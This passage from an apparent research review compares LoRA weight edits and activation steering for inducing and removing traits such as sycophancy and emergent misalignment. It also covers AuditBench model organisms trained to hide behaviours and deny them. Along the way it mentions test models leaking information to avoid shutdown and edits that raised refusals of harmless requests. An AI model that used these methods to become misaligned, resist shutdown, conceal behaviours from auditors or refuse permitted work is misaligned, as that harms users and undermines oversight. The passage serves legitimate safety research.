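LoRA adapters usually change many layers, while researchers often add a persona vector at only one. This difference makes many results hard to interpret, though Fierro and Roger did run all-layer activation steering as a supplementary comparison. Kunda and colleagues provide data that help separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of the type of edit.

They trained adapters for three harmless styles: overcomplicated analogies, bullet points and archaic, exaggerated language. They merged the adapters with task arithmetic, and also turned adapters into steering vectors with their first-order approximation. For comparison, they computed CAA vectors from the same style data. They requested the styles singly, in pairs and all together, which is harder than inducing one trait. The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier judged to show the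 requested style.

| Model | Merged adapters, all layers | Vectors from adapters, all layers | Vectors from adapters, one layer | CAA, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% | 40.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 26.2% |
| Average | 78.2% | 47.6% | 42.6% | 27.4% |

The adapters' 78.2% is higher than the 42.6% and 27.4% for single-layer steering, but editing weights may not explain the whole gap because the figures come from separate experiments with different setups. The merged adapters changed every layer, whereas the single-layer vectors came from other adapters that Kunda and colleagues trained only at the layer being steered.

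The all-layer vectors are a better match because they come from the same adapters that produced the 78.2%. In Qwen they reproduced most of the adapters' effect, but in Mistral and Gemma their scores were less than half as high. In Mistral, steering at every layer worked worse than steering at one. The number of layers therefore explains only part of the gap. The approximation's two sources of error, variation between prompts and nonlinear effects, presumably account for the rest.

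At a single layer, the vectors from adapters beat CAA in all three models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. Both methods add a fixed vector and started from the same style data, so weight editing at run time can't explain the difference. It must come from how the researchers found the vectors and set their strength.

Kunda and colleagues used the settings recommended in each earlier method's paper and did not tune them for these three models, so steering strength is a concern. One CAA answer from Mistral began "In the quambleence to Indubmandyly", which suggests that the vector was too strong for that model. The classifier scored only style, so the table doesn't show how many of each method's answers made sense.

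Results also varied widely by style. Averaged over the models, the merged adapters produced analogies in 74.2% of answers that called for them, the single-layer vectors from adapters in 20.2% and CAA in 2.1%. For bullet points, the figures were 94.3%, 63.5% and 42.9%. An analogy changes an answer's content, while bullet points mostly change its format. This resembles the difference between content and tone in sycophancy, but three styles are too few to establish a pattern.

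### Averaged vectors and trained ones

A persona vector adds the same amount at every token where it acts. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompts work differently. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They therefore train a steering vector v together with a gate that sets its strength at each token:

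h + α ReLU(w·h + b) v

Here w and b are trained parameters, and ReLU replaces a negative value with zero. If w·h + b is 1.5 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the method adds 1.5αv at the first and nothing at the second. On three benchmarks, including one for personas, these gated vectors outperformed existing activation steering methods, particularly when Heyman and Vandeputte required the text to stay coherent.

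*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including gated vectors, for making a model express general concepts. Each method learned from 72 pairs of answers per concept, and the researchers chose the strength that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency overall. The table shows changes from the unedited Gemma-2-2B, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
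|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gated vector, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Gated vectors, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

LoRA had more than three times the effect of a mean-difference vector and did about a ninth of the damage to fluency. However, gated vectors at all layers made the model express the concept more strongly than LoRA did, but with less relevant answers. In Xu and colleagues' test on psychopathy, a trained vector nearly matched LoRA while a mean-difference vector barely worked, which suggests that training matters for bad traits too.

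The amount of data may also matter. In Gemma-2-9B, mean-difference vectors kept much of their effect when Yang and colleagues computed them from only a few examples, while LoRA and the all-layer gated vectors needed more to approach their full effect. LoRA's lead could so be smaller in a study with few examples. Any activation method that Yang and colleagues tested that had a stronger effect than a prompt also did more overall damage.

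Of these studies, *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) matched the training of its weight and activation methods most closely, although it aimed to make models behave better. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that sets out the model's values. A second set of similar size was based on a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. They trained a LoRA adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first, then did the same with gated steering vectors. The second set is neutral, whereas Fierro and Roger's second set shows the opposite trait, so subtracting it should remove the style the two sets share without doubling the trait.

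With either difference applied, Qwen3.5-4B withstood about 30 percentage points more of the attacks that tried to manipulate it over several turns of conversation. This was more than three times the improvement from a mean-difference vector for refusal. In other tests, the model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown, and both differences almost eliminated the leaks. Both differences also made the model refuse 10 to 18 points more of the harmless requests and perform somewhat worse at programming and using software tools.

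The LoRA difference had a modest advantage when Lowet and Kurzeja varied the strength. Against attacks over several turns, it balanced defense and unnecessary refusals better than the refusal vector at every setting. The gated vectors defended better than the LoRA difference only at a strength of 1 or more, where they also caused more unnecessary refusals. Effects in three other model families were generally smaller and more variable. With similar training data and about the same number of trained parameters (426,000 for LoRA and 330,000 for the gated vectors), the choice between editing weights and steering activations mattered much less than in Fierro and Roger's tests.

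### Steering that outdid a fine-tune

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* gives the strongest results for activation steering. The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same programming prompts. They used the average difference in activations as a steering vector, adding it to the original model's activations while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. They then gave each model harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and counted the answers that were harmful and coherent.

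| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering also produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models on a second benchmark. The comparison required answers to be coherent, so broken text can't account for the higher rates. The steered models' harmful answers contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned models' did, so they would be easier to use. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase, which indicates that the content of the training mattered.

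However, the strengths of the two methods were not comparable. The researchers multiplied the steering vectors by 3 but left the fine-tunes at their original strength. With a steering coefficient of 1, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tune. With a coefficient of 2.5, the steered model's rate rose to 37.4%. The fine-tune's task vector can also be scaled up, and this is an obvious test that the researchers did not run.

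Even a factor of 3 may understate the difference. In Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers added a vector at each of four consecutive layers, and each vector already contained the changes that fine-tuning had made in earlier layers. Skip connections carry each addition forward, so the total by the fourth layer could be closer to 12 times the average change from fine-tuning. But steering acted only at those layers and stopped after the first few tokens of the answer, while the fine-tune's changes stayed active throughout. No coefficient would obviously make the two equally strong, so a fair comparison would tune both and report coherence at each setting.

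The exact rates are also uncertain. For Qwen3.5-27B at a strength of 3, the paper reports 23.3% in its main results but 12.8% in its test of different strengths, apparently on the same 313 prompts. This 10.5-point gap is larger than the difference between steering and fine-tuning for this model, but not larger than that difference for Qwen2.5-32B or Llama3.1-8B.

Like most tests of safety vectors, these benchmarks measure compliance with openly harmful requests, not malice. According to the paper, a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct requests for harm. The fine-tunes of Gemma and Llama complied slightly less often than the original models on StrongREJECT, but that doesn't show they had avoided broader misalignment.

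## How far does an edited trait generalize, and can it be taken out again?

A trait that a weight edit adds to a model may carry over to new prompts, new subjects, other fine-tunes of the same model and other model families. The evidence is fairly good for prompts and subjects and mixed for other fine-tunes, and for other families it comes only from image and audio models. Anyone who kept the weight delta can easily undo the edit, but removing one trait from a fine-tuned model without losing anything else it learned in fine-tuning is much harder. The most detailed attempt was to remove emergent misalignment from a 14-billion-parameter model. Three weight edits failed, but all three targeted the same weight directions.

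### New prompts and new subjects

Nearly every experiment so far has tested edits on prompts absent from the training data. The results depend on how unfamiliar the prompts are. In Fierro and Roger's sycophancy tests, weight edits worked better than persona vectors on new kinds of question. Prompts about a new subject are a harder test. For example, a model trained to give dangerous medical advice may or may not give dangerous advice about rewiring a lamp.

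In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in five chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families. They fine-tuned each model many times on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, varying settings such as the learning rate, amount of data and length of training. They then used another language model to judge how often the fine-tuned models showed the trait in the trained subject and in other subjects.

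For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models fell close to a single line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Each pair of subjects has its own constants a and b. In all 14 pairs in the main analysis, the line explained at least 90% of the variation. Predicting the results of a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

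Changing the learning rate or the length of training can reduce how much the trait spreads to other subjects, but mainly because the model learns the trait less well.

### Which layers the edit changes

The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers. Unsafe advice spread more steeply when they trained the first three layers than when they trained the last three. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The table shows what these slopes would mean if both lines had a = −1, a value chosen only for illustration.

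| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe do-it-yourself answers, first layers trained | Unsafe do-it-yourself answers, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| 50.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 97.7% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

A shallower slope reduces the spread only when the model has learned the trait well, a condition the researchers also state. The pattern held in all ten pairs of unsafe-advice subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed the slope by at most 0.13.

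Models trained to be sycophantic in one subject were about as sycophantic in new subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily. That seems plausible, since flattery sounds much the same in legal and medical answers, while dangerous advice about cooking requires different knowledge from dangerous advice about computer security.

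These results come from training, but they also matter for weight arithmetic, because a task vector from such a run is zero outside the trained layers. Someone might therefore train the early layers to build a broadly unsafe model organism, or the late layers to confine the behavior to one subject. Deleting the early layers from an existing task vector might not have the same effect as training only the late ones, because the late-layer changes were trained to work with the early-layer changes.

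The effect of activation steering did not depend on depth in the same way. Steering Qwen2.5-14B at its middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slopes were noisy with no consistent trend. So the layer where steering works best doesn't reliably indicate which layers to train.

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to that trait, provides some evidence that early layers are important. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI agents found a preference for cats transferred more strongly when LoRA changed only the early layers. In a follow-up with five animals, two LoRA ranks and three random seeds per setting, training layers 0 to 13 again transferred the preference more strongly than training all 28 layers. The paper leaves open how this depends on the learning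 rate and the amount of data.

### Data that breaks the pattern

The task a model learns also affects how far a trait spreads. In an experiment with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread less between subjects on harder tasks, defined as those the aligned model performed less accurately. The comparison covered only six tasks. This may be because a model uses the same internal computation in every subject for a task it has learned well, so changing it in one subject changes it in all of them.

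In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found that versions that learned to write it more often were less misaligned elsewhere. As they raised the LoRA rank from 1 to 64, the share of insecure code rose from 1.4% to 5.4%, while misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3% misaligned answers, compared with 3.4% for LoRA at rank 32. When the training data was openly bad medical advice, though, both methods produced more than 20%.

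Mukherjee and colleagues also varied the LoRA rank and found little change in the slope, but their models were smaller and the unsafe answers in their training data were openly so. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank experiment on models with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed low at every rank. They suggest that when a large model has few weights to train, reusing an existing misaligned persona is easier than learning the narrow skill separately. The rank experiment used one random seed, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a task vector for insecure code may contain broad misalignment or almost none, depending on the training.

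### Other fine-tunes of the same model

Weight deltas can transfer between models with a common ancestor. Sun and colleagues showed this by adding personality vectors to Korean and Chinese versions of Llama. For misalignment, the closest evidence involves activations rather than weights. Drake and Eberstadt took the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then added it to a second model that shared only the first model's pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

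The researchers had computed the direction from answers to the same eight questions they used for testing, so they also tried 20 new questions. On these, 6.3% of the pretrained base model's answers were misaligned with the direction applied, compared with 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with no edit. The effect carries over to new prompts, but it is small.

Applying this direction to the ordinary chat model produced no misaligned answers in 800. A persona vector computed in the chat model itself raised the rate to 11.5% at the same strength. The direction from the fine-tuned model may contain features specific to that fine-tune, which do not correspond to misalignment in the chat model.

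Removing the trait transferred even less well. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, deleting the model's own misalignment direction from its activations cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but deleting the direction learned from insecure code did not reduce them. Repairing a model may therefore require a direction from that model or from one trained on similar data.

Similar data seem to help. Nadaf compared three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The changes in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

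### Other model families

Copying a task vector into a model with different pretraining does almost nothing, as Rinaldi and colleagues found with image models. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* gets around this by transferring the effect of fine-tuning instead of the weight changes.

The paper uses models like CLIP, which turn images and text labels into vectors and choose the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. For a set of sample images and labels, the method records how much fine-tuning changed the cosine similarity of each image-label pair. If training on satellite photographs raised the similarity between one photograph and the label "forest" from 0.20 to 0.30, the entry for that pair is +0.10. The table has the same shape for every model, so tables from different model families can be added or subtracted.

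To apply a table to another model, the researchers look for a matrix A that changes that model's image vectors from f to

(I + αA)f

and reproduces the recorded changes as closely as possible. They find A by a form of least squares and multiply I + αA into the model's last layer. The edit needs sample images and the names of the labels, but nobody has to say which label belongs to which image.

The experiments covered six model families and eight tasks. Adding two tasks from two other families raised the target model's average accuracy on those tasks from 61.0% to 79.1% and 72.6%. Tables from the target model's own fine-tunes raised it to 83.6% and 76.7%, so transfer between families kept 80% and 74% of the gain. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell from 72.3% to 69.1%. Adding a random table of the same size made the model much worse at everything.

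Subtracting a table from another model family removed about as much of the target skill as subtracting the model's own table, but it reduced accuracy on the control tests about twice as much. This fits with the tables being only loosely similar across models. Tables for the same task in different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for different tasks in the same model.

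None of this shows that sycophancy or misalignment can move between families of chat models. The method also worked on models that match sounds to text, but it requires a model that scores its input against text labels, so it can't be used on text-only models. A developer who wants to give another chat model the same trait would currently do better to train it on the same data. The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found across families suggests that the trait would then spread to new subjects in roughly the same way.

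### A persona present before the bad training

Nadaf asked whether emergent misalignment uses something already present in a chat model, and whether editing the weights can remove it. In the first experiments, the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training, answered questions about medicine, finance, sports and programming. Nadaf then ran each answer back through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. The answer's wording was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the writer.

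Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each subject. The four-dimensional subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random ones. A larger subspace combining all the subjects overlapped by only 18% with a matching one for writing style. This suggests that the model uses a common representation of a reckless writer in all four subjects.

To test what these directions do, Nadaf recomputed them at three of the model's 48 layers and added the leading one at each layer while the model ran. The strength in the table is a fraction of the activation's typical length. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model also rated it coherent.

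| Strength | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

Random vectors of the same length produced no misaligned answers up to a strength of 0.30. The model fine-tuned on bad advice gave 27.7% misaligned answers, so a moderate injection made the original model more misaligned than fine-tuning did. The rate fell at a strength of 0.50 because almost all the text was incoherent. The peak is 45.4% when every question has equal weight and answers close to the training subject are excluded, and 58.3% when every answer is counted.

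### Measuring small changes in misalignment

Injection has a large effect, so counting misaligned answers is enough to detect it. For the weight edits, Nadaf used a more sensitive measure, the margin. Each test question has one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length, both written in advance. The margin is the average over the questions of

log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

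The margin is the log probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned answer, which is the same form as Xu and colleagues' preference score. If training raises the misaligned answer's log probability from −150 to −100 and the aligned answer's from −70 to −50, the margin rises from −80 to −50, an increase of 30 in natural-log units. The published bad-advice fine-tunes raised the margin by about the same amount.

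The margin can detect changes too small to alter the model's written answers. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, so counting them could not show whether an edit had made it slightly safer. But the margin compares two fixed texts, both of which may remain very unlikely, so it does not measure how often the model would misbehave in conversation.

### Three weight edits that failed

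One edit tried to remove the persona from a fine-tune and leave the rest. Let the columns of P be the persona directions from the three layers, at most 12 in all. For each weight matrix whose output goes straight into the model's main activations, the persona component of the fine-tuning update ΔW is

ΔW_persona = P(PᵀΔW)

Nadaf subtracted this component from the medical, financial and sports fine-tunes. The margin fell by 0.03, 0.15 and 0.09 respectively, after fine-tuning had raised it by about 30. In the medical and sports models, the trained bad advice weakened more than the broad misalignment did.

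The edit removed little, because the persona component made up only 0.3% of the update. If this share refers to squared size, it is close to chance, since 12 random directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space would contain about 12/5,120, or 0.23%, of the update. As a control, Nadaf removed random components of the same size, which also changed the margin slightly in two of the three models.

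In another edit, Nadaf tried to remove a model's misalignment while keeping its ability to write misaligned characters, such as villains in a story. Nadaf found a direction for each in the original model, subtracted the part they shared from the misalignment direction, and removed what remained from the weights. The margin for misalignment fell by 0.23, and the margin for writing misaligned characters fell by 0.46. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the edit removed misalignment selectively.

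The last edit cleared the persona directions from six weight matrices in the original model, two in each of the three layers. Nadaf then injected the leading persona direction again to test whether the edited model needed a stronger injection to become misaligned. The edited and unedited models both passed the threshold, a rise of 4 in the margin, at a strength of 0.15. The edited model's margin then rose about 21% faster. Injecting a random direction never reached the threshold. When Nadaf repeated the original procedure for finding the persona on the edited model, about 97% of the persona lay in the directions the edit had cleared.

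This shows that the edit did not remove the persona, but it is a weak test of whether weight edits can. The injection adds the direction directly to the activations, so clearing the matrices that write to the direction in those layers cannot block the injection. Apart from the cleared matrices, the later layers that respond to the direction remained intact. The other 45 layers could also still write to the direction, which probably explains how it reappeared. The edited model had never had harmful training, so the experiment did not test whether a trained trait can be removed.

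### The weight directions left untested

Nadaf acknowledges that all three edits rely on the assumption that a direction found in the activations is also the right direction to remove from the weights. This may not be true, because a change in an early layer can pass through many later layers before it pushes the activations toward the persona, and the change itself may point in a different direction.

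The small-edit approximation gives a better candidate. If h is the activation at some layer and u the persona direction there, a weight change τ moves the activation along u by about

τ·∇(h·u)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. This gradient identifies the weight changes that would strengthen or weaken the persona. Nadaf did not compute it, although it would take only one backward pass through the network per test prompt.

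The three bad-advice fine-tunes also share a group of weight directions. Their updates are about a hundred times more concentrated there than chance would predict. Nadaf stopped a new fine-tune from using these directions, but never removed them from a finished model. The constraint lowered the margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when the fine-tune was kept from using a random set. It also made the model much worse at writing bad characters, with that margin falling from 9.31 to 3.50. So the shared directions do affect misalignment, but they may be just as important for fiction.

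The negative result therefore applies to one way of choosing what to remove, in one model. The three edits were also tested only on the margin, not on written answers.

### Adding four bad-advice adapters

Nadaf also compared task arithmetic with joint training. Four LoRA adapters were each trained on one kind of bad data: insecure code or bad medical, financial or sports advice. Summing them gives a merged model trained on all four kinds, but never together. For comparison, Nadaf trained one adapter on the same total amount of data from all four subjects, and another on a harmless mixture of the same size. The table gives the rise in average log probability over the original model.

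| Adapter | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad subjects, trained together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four bad subjects, merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Four harmless subjects, trained together | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Before the experiment, Nadaf chose the misaligned answers alone as the main measure. On that measure, joint training moved the model by 12.6 more than merging did. The merged model also scored lower than three of the four separate adapters, which suggests that the adapters interfered with one another. Nadaf concludes that training on several kinds of bad data together teaches the model something that merging separately trained adapters does not.

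But the full margin gives the opposite result, with the merged model ahead by 9.2. Fine-tuning made the aligned answers more likely too, and merging increased their likelihood least. Nadaf could not explain the increase.

The harmless mixture is a reason to be cautious about both measures. It raised the likelihood of the misaligned answers almost as much as the merged bad adapters did, yet only 1.0% of the answers it wrote were misaligned, compared with 26.9% for the jointly trained bad adapter. Much of the increase in likelihood must come from something other than misalignment, perhaps the style or format of the training answers. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that merging transfers less misalignment than joint training.

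### Keeping only the largest part of an update

Singular-value truncation seems to show the opposite of Nadaf's result, that a trait can occupy a small and identifiable part of a weight delta. Singular value decomposition writes the update to a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The pieces are in order of size, so σ₁ is the largest. Truncation keeps only the first piece. If ΔW is [[3, 0], [0, 1]], the truncated update is [[3, 0], [0, 0]], which keeps 90% of the squared size.

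*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies this to AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviors. Their developers trained them to show a behavior, such as deferring to users, and then not to confess it. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the organism's, keeps only the largest piece of the difference in each matrix, and adds it back to the base model. An AI investigator then questions the resulting model to try to identify the hidden behavior. The hope is that the largest piece contains the behavior and the smaller ones contain the training against confession.

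Truncation substantially outperformed earlier methods on model organisms trained on synthetic documents that describe the behavior, but did little better than the baseline on those trained on conversations that demonstrate it. The paper's other method performed about as well without weight arithmetic. It compares the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model and amplifies the differences.

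The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different parts of the update. Truncation keeps the largest part, regardless of its direction. Nadaf used the original model's activations to choose which part to remove, and that part turned out to be tiny. A trait can be concentrated in the part that truncation keeps and almost absent from the part that Nadaf removed.

Keeping only one part of an update and removing that part are different tests. Gröger and colleagues found that either the shared part of a LoRA adapter or the remainder was enough for most of its effect on ordinary tasks. Similarly, the leading piece of an update might be enough to reveal a behavior even if deleting it would leave the behavior in place. Success on AuditBench means that an investigator could name the behavior, which may be possible just because the model talks about it. Truncation worked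 on models trained on descriptions and mostly failed on those trained on demonstrations. Nadaf's models were fine-tuned on demonstrations of bad advice, so there is little reason to expect truncation to have isolated their misalignment.

The studies disagree if one takes Nadaf's result to show that no weight edit can separate a trait from the rest of an update. The AuditBench results cast doubt on that interpretation, but they do not provide a method for removing misalignment.

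### Blocking the trait during training

Changing the activations worked better than editing the weights, especially during training. When Nadaf deleted the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero and stayed there after the deletion ended. Deleting random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. But deleting the persona directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, which fell from 90.2% to zero. The model may have lost the ability to act as any bad character, or it may have failed to learn from the data.

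Deleting the same directions after training, only while the fine-tuned model generated its answers, removed 36% of its misalignment. Preventing weight updates from using those directions during training barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. The training evidently reached the persona through other weight directions, which is consistent with the failure of the three later edits.

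Pushing the activations away from the persona is riskier than deleting it. Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from a misalignment direction while fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. When the steering was removed after training, misaligned answers had risen from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B version. Steering in random directions caused no increase, and the result held across three training seeds for each model. One explanation, which Nadaf attributes to Drake and Eberstadt, is that training moves the weights further toward the persona to cancel the steering, and this shift remains when the steering stops.
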